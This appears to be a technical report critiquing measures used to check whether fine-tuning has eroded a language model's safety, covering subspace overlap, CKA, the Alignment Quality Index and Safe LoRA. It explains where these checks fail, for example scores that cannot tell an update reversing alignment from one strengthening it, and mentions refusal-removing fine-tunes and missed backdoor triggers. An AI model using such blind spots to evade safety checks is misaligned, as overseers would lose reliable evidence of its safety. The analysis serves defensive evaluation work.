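Take any l-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, and choose perpendicular axes so that l of them span it. As in the derivation for cosine, each squared entry of a random unit vector averages 1/d, so on average l/d of the vector's squared length falls inside the subspace. A random k-dimensional subspace has k such vectors as its basis, which makes the average of ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F equal to kl/d. Dividing by min(k, l) gives the chance level:

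max(k, l) / d

Only the larger rank matters.

| Ranks | Dimensions (d) | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 4,096 | 0.002 |
| 8 and 64 | 4,096 | 0.016 |
| 8 and 64 | 2,048 | 0.031 |
| 8 and 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.5 |

A raw overlap means little without its chance level, which depends on the ranks being compared. In 4,096 dimensions, an overlap of 0.5 between ranks 8 and 64 is 32 times the chance level, but between ranks 8 and 2,048 it is exactly the average for two unrelated subspaces. Similarly, a floor and a wall have an overlap of 0.5, which is less than the average of 2/3 for two random planes in three dimensions.

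A rank of 2,048 is realistic for a full fine-tune, even if it seems artificial for an adapter. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and found that, on average, 54% of the available directions were needed to hold 90% of an update's squared length. If a developer compares a small adapter with a square update like that and keeps enough directions to hold 90% of the update's squared length, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.54.

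Computing (overlap − chance) / (1 − chance) puts scores from different ranks on a common scale, where unrelated subspaces average 0 and full containment scores 1. An overlap of 0.10 between ranks 8 and 64 becomes 0.086, and an overlap of 0.55 between ranks 8 and 2,048 becomes 0.10, so two very different raw scores are nearly equal after rescaling. Researchers often report multiples of chance instead, but these aren't comparable across ranks because their ceiling is d/max(k, l), which is 64 in the first case and 2 in the second.

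Random variation around the chance level is small. For uniformly random subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the overlap is about 0.001 for ranks 8 and 64, and 0.004 for ranks 8 and 2,048. An overlap of 0.52 for ranks 8 and 2,048 would be five standard deviations above chance, but the difference of about 0.02 would be negligible.

Angles also need to be compared with a chance baseline. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured an average principal angle of about 88.7° between small random subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions. The squared cosine of an 80° angle is 0.03, which is 15 times the chance overlap of two rank-8 subspaces in that many dimensions, even though 80° looks close to perpendicular.

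The chance level also changes with the definition of overlap. *GCPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, counts the part of an update that lies in k reference directions on the output side, the input side or both. *GCPO* derives the expected value for a random update as

1 − (d_out − k)(d_in − k) / (d_out d_in)

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix this is 0.031 at k = 64, about twice the one-sided figure, and 0.75 at k = 2,048.

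### Why unrelated fine-tunes overlap more than random subspaces

Two fine-tunes of the same model easily overlap more than random subspaces would. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compared fine-tunes of an image-recognition model for all 28 pairs of tasks. The overlap averaged 0.179, against a chance level of 0.018. Even the least similar pair, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of scenes (SUN397), had an overlap of 0.130, about seven times chance. The cosine between the updates averaged only 0.083, but its correlation with the overlap was 0.843 across the pairs, so here tasks that were similar by one measure were mostly similar by the other.

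Altaf ran a stricter control using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers labelled better and worse. In one run, Altaf swapped half the labels at random, so that they taught nothing about which answers were better. The resulting update used the same directions as the update from an ordinary DPO run, and its strongest direction held on average 5.7% of its squared length, against 5.8% in the ordinary run. The preferences therefore did not produce the shared directions. The result comes from one small model with a modest training strength, but it is a clear reason not to treat a high overlap with an alignment update as evidence of alignment.

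*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study closer to safety, has a similar problem. It computed four-dimensional "persona" subspaces from material in four domains, including medicine and code. These subspaces overlapped across domains by 0.513 on average, 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. But subspaces for writing style, computed the same way, overlapped by 0.801, so the high overlap is not specific to personas.

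Harmless fine-tunes of the same model are a better baseline, as they are for cosine similarity. They should have the same rank as the adapter being tested, because a difference in rank alone will shift the scores.

### When one subspace contains the other

Ye and Lim extended the Grassmann distance to subspaces of different dimensions. If A has dimension k and B has the larger dimension l, they look for the k-dimensional subspace inside B that is closest to A, and measure the distance to it. They prove that searching the other way, for the l-dimensional subspace containing A that is closest to B, gives the same answer. In both cases the distance is

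δ(A, B) = √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²)

where the θ's are the k principal angles.

This distance is 0 whenever one subspace contains the other. If a rank-64 update contains every direction of an 8-dimensional safety reference, its distance from the reference is 0 and its overlap is 1, regardless of its other 56 directions. The same update could also contain all eight directions of a harmful fine-tune, and its distance from that would also be 0, even if the safety reference and the harmful fine-tune were perpendicular. δ is therefore not a metric in the mathematical sense, because two subspaces can each be at distance 0 from a third and still be far apart.

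Ye and Lim also give a true metric, which treats each missing angle as 90°:

√(|k − l| π²/4 + θ₁² + … + θₖ²)

The extra directions now count, but they can dominate the distance, so a single cut-off would mainly sort adapters by rank. A rank-64 update that fully contains the 8-dimensional reference is at a distance of 11.8 from it, and one perpendicular to the reference is at 12.6. A rank-8 update perpendicular to the reference is at only 4.4.

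A simpler remedy is to report two shares, dividing ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F once by k and once by l. In the example, the update covers 100% of the reference, but only 8/64 = 12.5% of the update's directions lie within the reference. The chance levels in 4,096 dimensions are 1.6% and 0.2%. From the low second share, a developer can see that most of the update's directions remain unexamined, which neither the overlap nor δ would reveal.

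### What subspaces leave out

A subspace shows which directions an update uses, but not how strongly it uses them. For example, two rank-2 updates with the same singular vectors, one with singular values of 10 and 0.1 and the other with 0.1 and 10, have a subspace overlap of 1 but a cosine similarity of 0.02. *SAD-LoRA* (2026), a method for training an adapter to match a target update, adds a separate penalty for mismatched singular values because its penalty on principal angles can't detect this mismatch.

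An adapter's nominal rank can be much higher than the number of directions that meaningfully affect the model. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that the gradients of rank-16 adapters had an effective rank of only 1.3. If the finished updates are similarly concentrated in a few directions, an overlap computed over all 16 gives most of its weight to directions that barely affect the model.

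Comparing only output directions also leaves out which inputs trigger them. Two updates that write to the same output direction in response to perpendicular input directions have an output overlap of 1 but a cosine similarity of 0.

The subspace also doesn't capture the update's overall size, since multiplying ΔW by 100 leaves the subspace unchanged. LoRA software usually multiplies BA by α/r, where α is a constant the developer sets, so calculating the size from the adapter files requires including this multiplier. With α = 16, the multiplier is 2 at rank 8 and 0.25 at rank 64. Omitting it doesn't affect a cosine or an overlap, but in this example it distorts the ratio of the two updates' lengths by a factor of eight.

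For safety, the most serious problem with subspace overlap is that it ignores the sign of the update. If fine-tuning moves a model halfway back from its aligned weights to its base weights, the update is −½ times the change that alignment made. Both span the same subspace, so their overlap is 1, the same score as for an update that strengthens alignment. The cosine between the products is −1 for the update that reverses alignment and +1 for the one that strengthens it.

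## Comparing models of different width through their activations

We can't subtract the weight matrices of models of different width, because unit 17 of one model has no particular connection with unit 17 of the other. Units may not correspond even when the widths are equal. Reordering the units of a hidden layer and rearranging the neighbouring weights to match doesn't change the function the model computes, so two models trained separately can do similar work with differently ordered units. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's unit order, so we can subtract the parent's weights from its own.

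Activations can be paired by prompt, since both models can process the same prompts. Researchers run both models on the same m prompts and check whether prompts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

### How linear CKA works

The most common measure of this kind is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. The linear version takes four steps:

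1. Run the two models, of widths p and q, on the same m inputs and record one activation vector per input from a chosen layer. (A language model produces a vector for every token, so the researcher has to average them or pick one.) This gives an m × p table X and an m × q table Y.
2. Centre each column by subtracting its mean over the m inputs.
3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Both are m × m, whatever the widths. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j.
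4. Flatten K and L and take their cosine similarity:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Here is an example with three inputs, after centring:

| Input | Model 1 (width 2) | Model 2 (width 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| C | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0, −1) |

The rows of K are (2, 0, −2), (0, 2, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). The rows of L are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 24. The lengths of K and L are √40 and √18, so CKA is 24/√720, or 0.89.

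The two models arrange the inputs differently, even though the score is high. In Model 1, A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, while in Model 2 all three are equally far apart. Most of the score comes from the diagonals, which supply 16 of the 24 and compare each input only with itself.

### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first model's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the m inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has as many pairs as the narrower model has units. The similarity score is usually the average of the correlations or of their squares.

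Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating or reflecting one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Its square is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For unequal widths, one can pad the narrower table with columns of zeros. Padding is harmless here, although it doesn't help with weight matrices, because extra zeros leave every dot product between inputs unchanged.

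| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Unequal widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Compares two m × m tables |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Averages over the smaller width |
| Procrustes | Yes | Only after rescaling both tables to length 1 | No | Pads with zeros |

Some similarity measures, including CCA, ignore any invertible linear map of the activations because the next layer of a network could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that does this gives the same score to all full-rank activations once the width reaches the number of inputs. With 500 inputs and full-rank activations of width 4,096, some weighted sum of units can reproduce any pattern over the 500 inputs, so CCA finds perfect correlations between any two such models.

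The canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by the columns of X and Y. Their mean square is therefore the normalised overlap used for adapters of different rank. For widths p and q and m inputs, its chance level is about max(p, q)/m, so adding inputs lowers it only gradually. With widths of 2,048 and 4,096, the chance level is still 0.41 at 10,000 inputs.

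Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA treats all directions alike, however little the activations vary along them. They trained ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting points, and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA, which gives more weight to high-variance directions, matched the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for the CCA measures. All the measures did reasonably well on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, so this advantage may matter less for language models.

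### Why wide models look similar by chance

CKA works at any width, but its value still depends on width. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for its value on unrelated random activations, which for more than a handful of inputs is approximately

1 / √((1 + m/p)(1 + m/q))

The formula follows from a short calculation. If the entries of X are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each diagonal entry of K is a sum of p squares and is close to p. The off-diagonal entries have mean 0 and variance p. The squared length of K is therefore about mp² from the diagonal plus m²p from the off-diagonal entries. The same holds for L, with q in place of p. In the numerator, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, which leaves mpq from the diagonals. Dividing this by the product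 of the lengths of K and L gives the formula.

| Inputs (m) | Widths (p and q) | Chance CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,048 and 2,048 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 2,048 and 4,096 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.08 |

A developer who used 500 prompts to compare a narrow model and a wide one with the same aligned reference could find that the wide one appears closer only because of its width. The cosine of random vectors shows the opposite trend, settling towards 0 with a spread of 1/√n as their dimension n grows.

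The formula overstates the chance score for most real models, because their activations vary much more in some directions than in others. It still works if p and q stand for the effective number of directions in each model instead of the width. With 50 effective directions in each model and 500 inputs, the chance score falls from 0.89 to 0.09. The effective number differs between models and layers, so a developer can't calculate the chance score from the width alone.

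Murphy and colleagues tested the effect on random data by comparing a fixed 1,024 × 1,024 table with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The uncorrected CKA score rose steadily with the number of columns (the formula gives about 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000), while a corrected version stayed at zero. They then compared two image-recognition networks with brain activity recorded from people looking at the same pictures. The uncorrected score barely changed when they shuffled the pictures so that each brain response was matched with the wrong one.

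### Two ways to correct CKA

The debiased estimator, which Murphy and colleagues recommend, removes the diagonals, since they are the source of the inflation. It sets the diagonal of K to zero before centring, then replaces each off-diagonal entry kᵢⱼ with

kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(m − 2) − rⱼ/(m − 2) + s/((m − 1)(m − 2))

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and s is the sum of the whole table. After the same treatment of L, the score is again the cosine of the two tables. It can be negative, and it averages about 0 for unrelated activations at any width. On the brain data, it was zero for shuffled pictures and slightly positive for correctly matched ones in the functional MRI recordings. It found no alignment in the magnetic recordings, where the uncorrected score had been just as high for shuffled pictures as for matched ones.

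A permutation null is more general because it works for any measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the order of the inputs for one model, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. They take the 95th percentile of the results, τ, as the new zero point, and rescale the observed score s to

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

If the observed CKA is 0.91 and τ is 0.89, the calibrated score is 0.18. Shuffling leaves each model's own activations intact, so the null reflects their effective number of directions without requiring an estimate of it. For CKA, Gröger and colleagues found that the results closely matched those of an analytical bias correction.

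Greater model depth also inflates scores. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two 32-layer models, that is the maximum of 1,024 scores, which would be high even if all of them were noise. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers, the best score rose with the number of layers, even when they calibrated each pair of layers separately. Researchers can correct for this by applying the same shuffle to every layer of one model, finding the best match again, and repeating this with new shuffles to build the null distribution from the maxima.

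These corrections can change a study's conclusions. According to an influential hypothesis, models' activations converge as the models improve, even between language and vision models. Gröger and colleagues re-examined this hypothesis with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between the language model's capability and its CKA with the vision model from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

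Calibration hardly changed the results for mutual nearest neighbours, which finds the k inputs closest to each input in both models and measures the fraction the two lists share. With m inputs, the chance level is k/(m − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, and it doesn't depend on width. The measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same calibration with 500 shuffles.

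CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree for reasons unrelated to width. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still fail a CKA test, because stretching the large distances relative to the small ones changes CKA but leaves every input's neighbours the same. When comparing models of different width, I would report both a neighbour score and a corrected CKA, and investigate further if they disagree.

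Neither correction makes up for too few inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images. A version of CKA that focuses on close neighbours needed 30,000 and depended more on which images were in the sample. Safety tests often use a few hundred harmful requests, so their CKA scores may vary noticeably with the choice of requests.

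A permutation null, like DIEM's baseline, tests only whether two models are related at all, so it is of little use for comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent. Even separately trained models pass the test easily if the prompts fall into obvious groups such as poetry, programming and crime, since any competent model will separate those. Shuffling prompts only within each group makes the test stricter, because the models then have to agree on finer distinctions.

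### Do the scores track behaviour?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether differences in activations correspond to differences in what a model can do. In one test, they deleted directions from the activations of BERT, a small language model from 2018, starting with those of least variance. They measured the damage with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They judged whether a change was noticeable by comparing it with the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

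CKA did not pass that threshold until 97% of the directions in the last layer had been deleted, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance passed it with about 85% deleted, when accuracy was 70%. PWCCA, a CCA variant that gives more weight to the more important directions, passed it with about 55% deleted, when accuracy was 75%.

CKA is insensitive here because it depends on the fourth power of the spread along each direction. A direction with a tenth of another's spread counts one ten-thousandth as much. If we delete a direction that accounts for 1% of the squared length of K, the CKA between the original and damaged activations is still √0.99, or about 0.995. If a model's refusals depend on such a direction, fine-tuning could remove it with almost no change in the score.

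Ding and colleagues then built larger tests. In each, they took the most accurate model as the reference, measured every other model's distance from it, and computed the rank correlation between that distance and the difference in accuracy. These are the main results for language models:

| What differed between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point and layer | Film-review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
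| Starting point and deleted directions | Film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed of fine-tuning | Trick sentences (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of pre-training and fine-tuning | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds of pre-training and fine-tuning | Number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The HANS row is the closest to a safety check. It covers 100 fine-tunes of one BERT model, which performed similarly on ordinary sentences but scored from 0 to nearly 60% on trick sentences. Distances computed only from the models' activations on ordinary sentences partly predicted the differences on the trick sentences. This suggests that a model's activations on harmless prompts can carry some information about how it will behave on others. The correlations almost disappeared on harder tests in which the models also differed in pre-training. All these comparisons are between layers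 of equal width, so they don't show how well any of the measures works across widths.

A low CKA score, like a high one, is inconclusive. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, changed models' CKA values substantially while leaving their behaviour nearly the same. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that moved a single input's vector in one of two identical sets of activations. CKA fell almost to zero, although a classifier could still separate the classes just as well.

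Other changes that don't affect what a model computes can also lower CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units can push CKA towards zero between two networks that compute the same function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower it. If the useful activity occupies k dimensions and CKA is measured on m inputs, adding enough noise to one of two copies of a network lowers CKA to roughly √(k/m) or less, which is 0.1 for five dimensions and 500 inputs.

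Measures that compare outputs may work better than those that compare activations. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reset individual layers of trained networks, either to their values from before training or to new random values, and measured the loss of accuracy. CKA distinguished the two kinds of reset, but it predicted accuracy less well than the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions.

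*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, tests whether pairs of models with more different activations also make more different predictions. It also builds groups of models that are alike within a group and different between groups, then checks whether each measure recovers the groups. This second design would suit safety research well. A researcher could fine-tune one model many times with and without refusal examples, confirm that the two groups differ in attack success rate, and check whether a similarity score separates them.

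### Common descent and preserved safety

REEF uses CKA for a different purpose, to tell whether one language model derives from another. A company might suspect that a competitor has copied its open model, fine-tuned it and released it as original work. CKA suits this problem because reordering or rotating the copied model's units doesn't hide its origin, and the models can still be compared after some units are removed. A sensible baseline is the CKA between models known to have separate origins. A baseline from shuffled inputs would be too low, because independently trained language models also learn many of the same distinctions.

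A high CKA with an aligned model is evidence about where a model came from, but only weak evidence that it still refuses harmful requests. A good test of descent should ignore the effects of fine-tuning, which a good test of safety has to detect. Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, and a descent test should still identify the result as a descendant of GPT-3.5. A descent test should also find no relation between two models that different companies trained from scratch on different data, even if both models were taught to refuse harmful requests.

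### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, use activations to score a single model, without a second model for comparison. Their Alignment Quality Index (AQI) measures how well a model's activations separate safe text from unsafe text. They combine the activations of all layers in a weighted average, with weights trained to push the two groups apart, and then compute two standard measures of how distinct the groups are. Let D be the distance between the two group centres, W the total squared distance of the points from their own centre, and n the number of points. For two groups of equal size, the measures are

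1/XBI = nD²/W

CHI = (n − 2) nD²/(4W)

and AQI is a weighted average of the two, with equal weights by default. XBI and CHI stand for the Xie–Beni and Calinski–Harabasz indices.

Borah and colleagues combine them because they regard the first as a measure of local compactness and the second as a measure of global separation. But for two equal groups, CHI equals 1/XBI multiplied by (n − 2)/4, which is 249.5 with 500 texts in each group. Averaging them therefore adds no information. The raw total also grows with the number of texts, so two developers with test sets of different sizes would get different scores for the same model.

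Width affects AQI too. If the groups differ by a fixed amount along one direction and the activations are equally noisy in all the others, doubling the width doubles W and halves the score. Borah and colleagues warn that a score of 0.70 in one model may not mean the same as 0.70 in another, and suggest calibrating the score for each model against human or automated judgements of its answers.

The main experiment compared AQI with two automated ratings of answers from variants of Llama-2-Chat 7B, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. AQI was 0.85 for a model trained on preference data, 0.78 for one trained with human feedback and 0.65 for one fine-tuned without any safety data. G-Eval, one of the two ratings, gave the same models 0.82, 0.75 and 0.60. Under attack prompts, the model trained on preference data scored 0.40 on AQI and 0.42 on G-Eval. The two measures agree closely, but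 the comparison covers only three models from one family.

Borah and colleagues emphasize cases where AQI and the ratings disagree more than cases where they agree. When they fine-tuned the preference-trained model further on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary conversations, its G-Eval score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, while AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68. They interpret this as an early warning of damage that isn't yet visible in the answers. It could equally be a false alarm, because the experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned model later became less safe or was easier to attack. Measuring the attack success rate under jailbreaks before and after the fine-tuning would help settle this.

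They also see it as an advantage that AQI stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 as they made the model's word choices more random, while G-Eval dropped from 0.82 to 0.42. But G-Eval's drop may reflect a real decline in the answers users would get at the more random settings, which a constant score would fail to detect.

### How the choice of prompts decides what a score detects

Borah and colleagues' test set, LITMUS, has 5,000 safe prompts from a general-knowledge exam benchmark and 5,000 unsafe ones from collections of harmful requests and hate speech. A typical safe prompt asks who discovered penicillin, and an unsafe one asks how to launder money. The groups differ in topic, vocabulary and style as well as safety, so a model could separate them perfectly without any tendency to refuse. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic and wording may drive the clusters. One control would be to compute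 AQI for the pre-trained model, which has had no safety training. Another would be to use similarly worded safe and unsafe prompts, such as how to kill a frozen computer process and how to kill a neighbour.

CKA has a similar problem when the prompts mix harmless and harmful requests. If the difference between the two groups accounts for 90% of the squared length of both tables, CKA will be about 0.9 even if the models have nothing else in common. An aligned model and a damaged one both distinguish requests for recipes from requests for bomb-making instructions, so they may score close to 1 even if they respond very differently to the harmful ones.

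Using only harmless prompts is worse in one respect, because a fine-tune that changes activations only on harmful requests will score a perfect 1. Using only harmful prompts removes the large split between harmful and harmless ones and makes differences in refusal easier to detect, but the score then covers only the kinds of harm in the sample. Seth and colleagues' medical fine-tune refused most HarmBench prompts but few AdvBench prompts, so the choice of sample can matter a lot. Like a behavioural test, this comparison can miss a backdoor unless one of the prompts happens to contain the trigger.

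## Building an aligned reference and scoring updates against it

The usual aligned reference is the difference between two published models. Meta, for example, released Llama-2-7B both as a raw pre-trained model and as a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Subtracting the first from the second, one weight matrix at a time, gives the alignment matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_base

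*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) scores LoRA updates against V to find those that endanger safety. Several later methods reuse V, and one reuses the whole score.

### How Safe LoRA works

Safe LoRA runs after fine-tuning. It treats each weight matrix that has an adapter as a separate "layer" and takes these steps:

1. Compute V for that matrix from the two published models.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F. If the matrix has d outputs, C is d × d.
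3. Multiply the update by C. Hsu and colleagues call the result, CΔW, the projected update.
4. Flatten ΔW and CΔW and take their cosine similarity.
5. If the score is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, keep ΔW.

A developer can also decide in advance how many layers to replace, and then replace those with the lowest scores. Hsu and colleagues interpret a low score as a large deviation from the alignment matrix, and hypothesise that such deviations cause the loss of safety.

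The standard projection matrix, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, keeps the part of an update that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and removes the rest. Hsu and colleagues prefer to use C in its place because C takes 0.0086 seconds to compute, while the standard matrix takes 2.17.

### What Safe LoRA achieved

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices, for a total of 64 adapted layers. GPT-4 scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and keyword matching measured the attack success rate (ASR). Before fine-tuning, the model had a harmfulness score of 1.058 and an ASR of 3.0%.

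| Training data | Harmfulness, plain LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | ASR, plain LoRA | ASR, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.055 | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.297 | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Alpaca | 2.25 | 1.09 | 86.7% | 6.7% |

On the dialogue data, a threshold of 0.35 flagged seven of the 64 layers, and the quality of the summaries hardly changed (their word-overlap score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%). Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35% of its layers, which lowered its attack success rate (ASR) from 20.6% to 10.3%. Gemma's ASR fell from 93.3% but was still 32.4%. These models are now old, so the results matter mostly because later papers use Safe LoRA as a baseline.

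These results also support the repair more strongly than the score. For the purely harmful dataset, Hsu and colleagues replaced every layer, so the score did not distinguish between layers. When they raised the harmful share of the dialogue data to 30% and then 50%, they replaced 18 and 34 layers. This increase suggests that the score responds to harmful training if one fixed threshold produced both counts, but not if the researchers chose the counts themselves. A useful control would be to replace seven layers at random and see how much of the improvement remains.

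### Why the exact projector flags nothing

The algebra from here to the end of the discussion of sign is this report's own check and uses only Hsu and colleagues' definitions.

Suppose V is square and has full rank, as we would expect when alignment training has changed all the weights. Then V has an inverse, and the textbook projector simplifies:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. The columns of a full-rank 4096 × 4096 matrix span all 4,096 output directions, so there is nothing to remove. Every update therefore scores exactly 1, and no threshold below 1 flags any layer.

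This conflicts with Hsu and colleagues' own finding that the exact projector lowered harmfulness on the purely harmful dataset to 1.18, since the identity should have left it at 4.66. V might not have full rank in practice. Rounding could also be responsible, because computing VᵀV squares the ratio between V's largest and smallest singular values, and inverting the result can greatly magnify small errors. In either case, a "safety subspace" does not explain the improvement.

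The exact projector separates updates when V has low rank, such as when the developer aligned the model with a LoRA adapter. It also separates them when the matrix has more outputs than inputs. If V is 11,008 × 4,096, its columns span at most 4,096 of the 11,008 output directions, and a random update scores about √(4,096/11,008) = 0.61. This score is due to the shape of the matrix and is unrelated to safety.

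### What the approximate score measures

C is not a projector, even approximately. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of V and u₁, u₂, … the matching output directions. C multiplies the part of the update along uⱼ by sⱼ²/‖V‖_F, so it strengthens some directions relative to others but doesn't remove any that V contains. If wⱼ is the share of the update's squared length along uⱼ, the score is

ρ = Σ wⱼsⱼ² / √(Σ wⱼsⱼ⁴)

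A small example shows the consequence. Let V have singular values 2 and 1, so that C is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1:

| Update | After multiplying by C (up to scale) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along V's stronger direction | (4, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1), along V's weaker direction | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1), an equal mixture | (4, 1) | 5/√34 = 0.86 |

An update confined to the direction that alignment changed least gets the same perfect score as one confined to the direction it changed most. The score falls only when an update mixes directions that C stretches by different amounts. It therefore measures mixing, but Hsu and colleagues' interpretation holds only if it measures closeness to V. If V has singular values of 2 and 1, for example, even V itself scores only 0.94, the cosine between V and CV.

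The score also has a chance level that depends on V. For an update spread evenly over all d output directions, the formula gives

ρ = √(m/d), where m = (Σsⱼ²)² / Σsⱼ⁴

Here m is an effective number of directions, defined as it was for cosine similarity between uneven random vectors. If V has 500 effective directions out of 4,096, an unrelated update scores about 0.35, which happens to be the threshold that Hsu and colleagues used for the dialogue data. If V has 2,000, an unrelated update scores 0.70. The same threshold can therefore flag almost every update in one model and none in another, even if the updates are equally safe.

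The score of an unrelated update also depends on the matrix's shape. If V were pure noise with independent entries, unrelated updates would score about √(d_in/(d_in + d_out)), where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. This is 0.71 for square matrices of any width, such as the 4096 × 4096 query matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.89 for that model's 1024 × 4096 value matrices. A cut-off of 0.75 would flag every query update in this example and no value updates. Real alignment matrices are not pure noise, but the example shows why a developer should calculate the score expected by chance for each matrix before choosing a threshold.

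### Why the repair can work even if the score does not

The replacement step itself has a large effect on the update's size. The multipliers sⱼ²/‖V‖_F add up to ‖V‖_F, so their average over d directions is ‖V‖_F/d. For a square matrix, this equals the root-mean-square change that alignment made to each weight. If that change was 0.001, C shrinks the update a thousandfold on average. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, ‖V‖_F would then be about 4.1, and even a direction that accounts for 1% of ‖V‖_F² would have a multiplier of only 0.04.

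Replacing ΔW with CΔW is thus close to deleting the update and restoring the aligned model's weights in that layer. The results fit this explanation. After Hsu and colleagues made this replacement in every layer of the Llama-2 model trained on harmful data, its ASR was 3.0%, the same as before fine-tuning, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, was 6.34, compared with 6.31 originally. Deleting the whole adapter would presumably have worked as well. Full fine-tuning followed by the same repair also gave an ASR of 3.0%.

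Hsu and colleagues also compute a second score, which adds up 1/(1 + ‖CΔW − ΔW‖) over the layers. They report 0.80 for Alpaca, 0.73 for the dialogue data and 0.45 for the purely harmful data, and they use the low value for the harmful data to justify replacing every layer. Because CΔW is usually tiny, the distance is nearly the length of ΔW, so this score mostly reflects the size of the update. It falls as the harmfulness scores for the three datasets rise (2.25, 2.63 and 4.66), but it doesn't follow the ASRs, since the Alpaca model had an ASR of 86.7% and the dialogue model only 45.5%.

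### The score ignores sign

Multiplying ΔW by −1 also multiplies CΔW by −1, so the cosine between them stays the same. The cosine is also never negative, because none of C's multipliers is negative. Like subspace overlap, the score therefore doesn't distinguish an update that strengthens alignment from one that reverses it.

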